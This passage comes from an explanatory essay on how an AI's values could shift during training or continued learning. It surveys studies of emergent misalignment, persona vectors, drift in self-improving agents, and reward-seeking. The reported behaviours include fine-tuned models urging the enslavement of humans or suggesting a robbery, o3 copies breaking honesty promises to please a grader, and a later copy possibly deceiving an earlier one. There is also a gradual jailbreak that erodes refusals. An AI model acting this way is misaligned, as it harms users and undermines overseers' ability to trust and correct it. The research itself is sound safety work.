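Both could be right, since innate drives may limit which values can spread while culture determines which ones do. Attitudes to slavery changed far too quickly for genes to explain, so someone who knew only people's innate drives could not have predicted when they would change. The twin evidence can't settle the dispute, because it mostly compares people who grew up in the same society.

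Another commenter thought engineers should raise an AI much as parents raise a child, and compared designing a reward function to editing a baby's genes in the hope of producing the next Nelson Mandela. Byrnes agreed that the environment matters, and that an identical twin of Mandela who had spent his whole life among the Yanomami, a people of the Amazon, would probably have had quite different goals. But he thinks no upbringing can make up for a sufficiently bad reward function. He also expects that an AI that never stops learning will keep changing in the real world, where its designers have little control over what it experiences.

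If innate drives matter most, a forecaster would learn most from the AI's reward function. If culture matters most, it would be more useful to know what the AI reads and whom it admires, and a new group of users might change it much as a congregation changes a convert.

### How an AI would differ from a person

The human cases may be least informative about the direction of change, because engineers could give an AI drives that no person has. Converts tend to move towards values that human groups reward, such as tradition and benevolence. An AI with no desire for company or approval might have no reason to adopt those values. Byrnes expects developers to give AIs unfamiliar drives unless they make a great effort not to.

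An AI also has no fixed lifespan. Suppose a learner has a 1% chance of an abrupt change in each year of experience. The chance of at least one change is then about 39% over fifty years and more than 99% over five hundred, which a fast computer might get through in much less calendar time. Older adults' values seem to change less, so the risk might fall with age, but nobody knows whether an AI's values would also become more stable.

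Software faults and deliberate edits would take the place of lesions, and they could cause changes that no lesion causes. One wrong minus sign in the reward function could make an AI seek out what its designers wanted it to avoid, whereas tumour patients usually keep most of their old goals. Engineers could record every edit, so they could date a change more precisely than a surgeon can date the start of a tumour. They could also undo the edit, although the AI might already have learned from its effects.

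Some changes would not be traceable to a faulty line of code. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that copies of one system will gradually diverge as they encounter different users and tasks. Unwanted changes can result from harmless work or from an attack. In an attack closer to recruitment than to brain damage, someone could pose as a chemistry student and ask a long series of innocent-looking questions that gradually weaken the system's refusal to give dangerous help.

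Engineers can save an AI's state and copy it, which is the greatest advantage for forecasting how it will change. They could take a hundred identical copies, give half of them a new experience and compare the results. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which developers run a system through many possible histories before release and then monitor how each copy is changing. Current methods rarely include this. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, warns that many alignment techniques assume a single model that doesn't change.

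Such tests would still miss rare changes. If none of a hundred copies changed, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 30,000 changes among a million copies. The tests would also have to resemble the situations the copies encountered later. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that this may be hard because a system's answers influence what its users do next. Small differences between two copies could therefore grow until their histories had little in common.

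An AI's saved state can still be hard to understand, but separate forecasts for each drive would help. Engineers could see that the AI favoured a plan mainly because it expected approval, even if they couldn't follow the plan. If expected approval made up a growing share of its plans' appeal, they might notice a change in its values before its behaviour changed, as long as the forecasts stayed accurate.

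Byrnes also discusses keeping an earlier copy of the learner and letting it veto some of the later one's decisions. He thinks this might help, but the later copy could learn to deceive the earlier one. The later copy might also have changed for the better, in which case the earlier one would hold it back.

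## Sudden changes of character in today's AI models

The closest evidence from real AI systems comes from large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT. A company trains one to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, then trains it further to behave as a helpful assistant. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes this second stage as traditionally a single pass over a fixed set of examples. After that, the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay the same until someone trains it again. The model also has no steering subsystem that keeps rewarding it while people use it.

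Language models are therefore a poor guide to what a brain-like learner would do, but they are much easier to experiment on than people, because researchers can copy and retrain them. Researchers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it a little more on a small set of examples.

### Insecure code and harmful aims

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. According to a Japanese press summary from Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, meaning ones at odds with human values, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it sometimes gave violent advice.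 Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the request framed as educational. The educational version is the more informative control because its answers were also insecure. Apparently it mattered whether the flaws looked like something a helpful assistant would write. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The main test had only eight questions, so it is easy to read too much into the 20% figure.

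The basic result has held up well. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Bad advice in every field produced broad misalignment, while correct advice in the same fields did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

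They also produced the effect in another model, o3-mini, through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The bad advice used for fine-tuning had come from a model told to be wrong, so the text might have carried traces of a malicious author. In reinforcement learning, the grader that rewarded wrong answers supplied only a score, with no text to carry such traces.

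### When the change happens

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for the moment during fine-tuning when a model's behaviour changes from aligned to misaligned, and reported that the transition was sharp. They fine-tuned only a very small add-on to the model, so that they could follow what it learned as a single direction. They compared the path of training over the few steps before each point with the path over the few steps after it, to see whether training was going straight or turning.

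Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and risky financial advice. The model became misaligned, and training turned at around step 200, but the turn did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. Later training had many turns, whether the model was getting better or worse. The study used one model and one main dataset, so Turner and colleagues may still be right about theirs, but a turn is not yet a dependable sign that a model is becoming misaligned.

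The way researchers count misaligned answers can also make a gradual change look sudden. Rao and colleagues, like Turner's group, used another AI to score each answer from 0 to 100 and counted it as misaligned if it scored below 30. Suppose the average score falls steadily and individual answers vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. The share of misaligned answers rises only from 0 to 2% as the average falls from 90 to 50, then jumps to 84% as the average falls another 30 points.

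Other evidence suggests that misalignment grows along with the narrow skill. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that models that had learned the narrow data better were usually more misaligned in general. They tried several training schedules to find a model that had learned the bad financial advice equally well without the broader change, but found none. Even so, the whole change happens within a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, which is abrupt for a system whose weights normally don't change.

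### Directions for a character

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Some traits correspond to a direction in these numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, describes how researchers at Anthropic find these directions, which they call persona vectors. They start from a description of a trait, such as evil, collect activations from answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and subtract the second group's average from the first's. If there were only two activations, averaging (4, 1) in evil answers and (1, 1) in the others, the vector would be (3, 0). In a technique called steering, researchers add the vector to the activations to strengthen the trait or subtract it to weaken the trait.

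Wang and colleagues used a different method, which split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, and looked for those that had become more active after bad training. They named the feature with the most control over misalignment "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features involved sarcasm. Some retrained o3-mini models wrote about playing a "bad boy" in their reasoning.

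Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona directions form early in a model's first stage of training and still work in the finished assistant. Together these results suggest that the bad examples made the model more likely to act like a villain it had already learned in the first stage of training, rather than creating a new one.

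In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues reject this explanation. In their tests, fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions that resembled the training data, with resemblance measured from the original model's activations. Models instructed to act evil showed no such pattern on average. But the correlation ranged from −0.66 in one model to 0.69 in another, so the average is weak evidence about evil personas in general. A persona could also be easier to bring out with questions like those used to train it.

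Their other objection is harder to answer. Soligo's group had found that models trained on different bad data developed very similar misalignment directions, but Li and colleagues found this only when the datasets had a similar format. In a model trained on bad medical advice, 4.5% of answers were misaligned. Removing that model's own misalignment direction cut the figure to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. Models may learn several villain personas, or they may go wrong in several ways that have little to do with villains. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that even models with matching directions may not use the same components.

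### Undoing it

The misaligned GPT-4o was easy to repair. After Wang and colleagues trained it on 120 examples of secure code, misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it on 120 examples of correct health advice instead brought them down to 0.5%, even though the misalignment had come from training on code. This looks like the opposite of hysteresis, since the training that caused the misalignment used 6,000 examples.

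The repair may have been incomplete. After longer training, the model trained on good health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The health advice may have suppressed the spread of the bad habit without removing it.

Rao and colleagues at first saw an even quicker recovery, after only 40 good examples, and the model then stayed aligned when they gave it bad advice again. But their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the repaired model misaligned again.

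### Forecasting which data will do it

Wang and colleagues found one promising warning sign. The toxic persona feature rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. However, they compared separate models trained on different mixtures, whereas researchers looking for critical slowing down follow a patient over time. The result therefore doesn't show that the feature would rise before the behaviour within a single training run.

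Other measures need no fine-tuning. For 822 questions, Li and colleagues measured how far the original model's activations were from the average for the training data. This distance had an average correlation of −0.73 with how harmful the answers became after fine-tuning. However, they averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best-performing layer of each model, so a forecast for any single question would be less accurate. Zhang and colleagues worked with individual questions and could explain 20 to 50% of the variation in scores from activations before fine-tuning.

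Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied how far bad behaviour spreads from one subject to another. They found that the rates in the two subjects follow a line:

z(new subject) = α + β × z(trained subject)

Here z converts a percentage into its position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe DIY advice 31% of the time, and a model at 84% for medical advice would be at 54% for DIY. For each pair of subjects, five models from different families fell close to the same line. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were less accurate, typically explaining about two-thirds of the variation in unsafe behaviour. Using the formula also requires training the model and measuring its behaviour in the first subject.

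Developers also have some control over the line's slope. Training only the last three layers made the line flatter, so a model could learn the narrow behaviour with less of it spreading. Common ways of restraining training mostly reduced the spread by making the model learn less.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested prediction most directly in *Alignment Forecasting*. They wrote more than 5,000 questions of the form "would training this model on this data make it more sycophantic?", covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Their best system had an AI inspect the data, then combined its ratings with how common each failure was and how the model behaved before training. Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it didn't, the system ranked the first as riskier 80% of the time. Leading AI models without this system scored between 48% and 65%, where guessing would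 score 50%. Models asked to forecast their own changes scored 45%.

This is a real forecast, because the test used models and datasets the system had not seen, but it is not accurate enough to rely on. When Chen and colleagues balanced the test so that half the cases were failures, the system was right about 70% of the time. Only 22% of cases in the original test were failures. At that rate, about 39% of the system's warnings would be correct if it were equally accurate for failures and non-failures. The tests also used multiple-choice answers, which may not match how a model behaves in conversation.

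### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning can change what a model pursues without changing its behaviour in training. A model that pursues what its developers intend and one that pursues a high score will act identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these aims by changing the model's beliefs.

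Researchers took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other set described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished at any cost. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

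| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later copy's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader rose over the run, though more in some tests than others. The experiment covered only coding, and it can't show how the released o3 would behave because these copies had no safety training. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the earlier copy, so they also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. But that can't easily explain why the gap between the two sets grew.

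*Physics of RL*, a post with a simple mathematical model, suggests why reward-seeking might spread. If thinking about the grader earns slightly more reward than a task-specific trick, training makes it more common. Unlike the trick, it can help with many tasks, so training on each task can reinforce it in the others. The post therefore predicts that more varied training favours reward-seeking. It also warns against taking the details of the mathematical model too seriously, and proposes testing the idea in simple experiments with language models.

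In a simplified example, the odds that a model thinks about its grader double in each round of training. If it starts at 0.01%, it reaches 1.3% after seven rounds, 45% after thirteen and 93% after seventeen. Someone who checked a hundred answers per round would probably see almost nothing for the first few rounds and then a rapid rise, though the odds had grown at the same rate throughout. The starting rate matters a great deal, and Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a similar model to illustrate how traits that are already common can get further ahead. Researchers have yet to measure whether real training follows such simple rules.

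### Models that keep learning

Some newer systems do change after release, because companies update them or because they learn from their own work. The evidence so far shows gradual erosion more than sudden conversion. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that AI agents trained on their own output became less safe even when that output contained nothing harmful. *SEABench* (2026) tests for the same danger by comparing agents before and after a series of ordinary self-improvements, with no attacker involved.

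Ordinary updates can also change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tracked 15 aspects of behaviour while models learned new tasks. Fine-tuning on examples caused the largest and fastest changes, while reinforcement learning with checkable answers caused much smaller ones. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) fine-tuned two models on harmless instructions and found that the examples with the largest gradients, which push the weights to change most, also reduced safety most. A developer can measure the gradients beforehand and leave those examples out.

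Drift is hard to detect in models, as it is in people, because their answers are noisy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) first compares two samples from one unchanged model to measure how much apparent drift is noise. When it finds no change, it states how large a change it could have missed. In one case, a single overall score would have missed a real change because only some tendencies had changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, likewise found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways.

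### A new value or a new part

Perhaps the fine-tuned GPT-4o began to play a different character rather than acquiring new values. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes fine-tuning as a push along a persona direction, which opens paths already in the weights. Even the helpful assistant may be such a character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how far a model has moved from its usual assistant character towards other roles. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found signs that switching between the assistant and a role-played character shares some machinery with switching between the assistant and a story.

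The quick repairs and the villain stories fit this view, as does a result from Rao and colleagues. Their misaligned models gave harmful answers to innocent questions but showed little change on a standard test of harmful requests. A system that had come to value harm should have complied with such requests more often. About four in five of the insecure-code model's answers to the unrelated questions were not misaligned, which would be odd if a new general goal were guiding its choices.

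Højmark's late copies of o3 are a better candidate for a change of value. Their choices followed the grader across different coding tasks and reversed when their beliefs about the grader reversed, as we would expect if they were pursuing its approval. They could still have been playing a part, such as that of a student who will do anything to pass.

One way to test whether a model is playing a role or has adopted a new value would be to give it a long task in which pursuing the suspected goal requires a sacrifice, and to keep reminding it that it is a helpful assistant. A role should fade with the reminders, while a value should persist and shape the model's plans. Most studies of emergent misalignment scored single answers, which can't show whether the model was playing a role. The distinction would matter less to a customer if the model had access to her bank account, since a model playing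 a thief could still steal her money.
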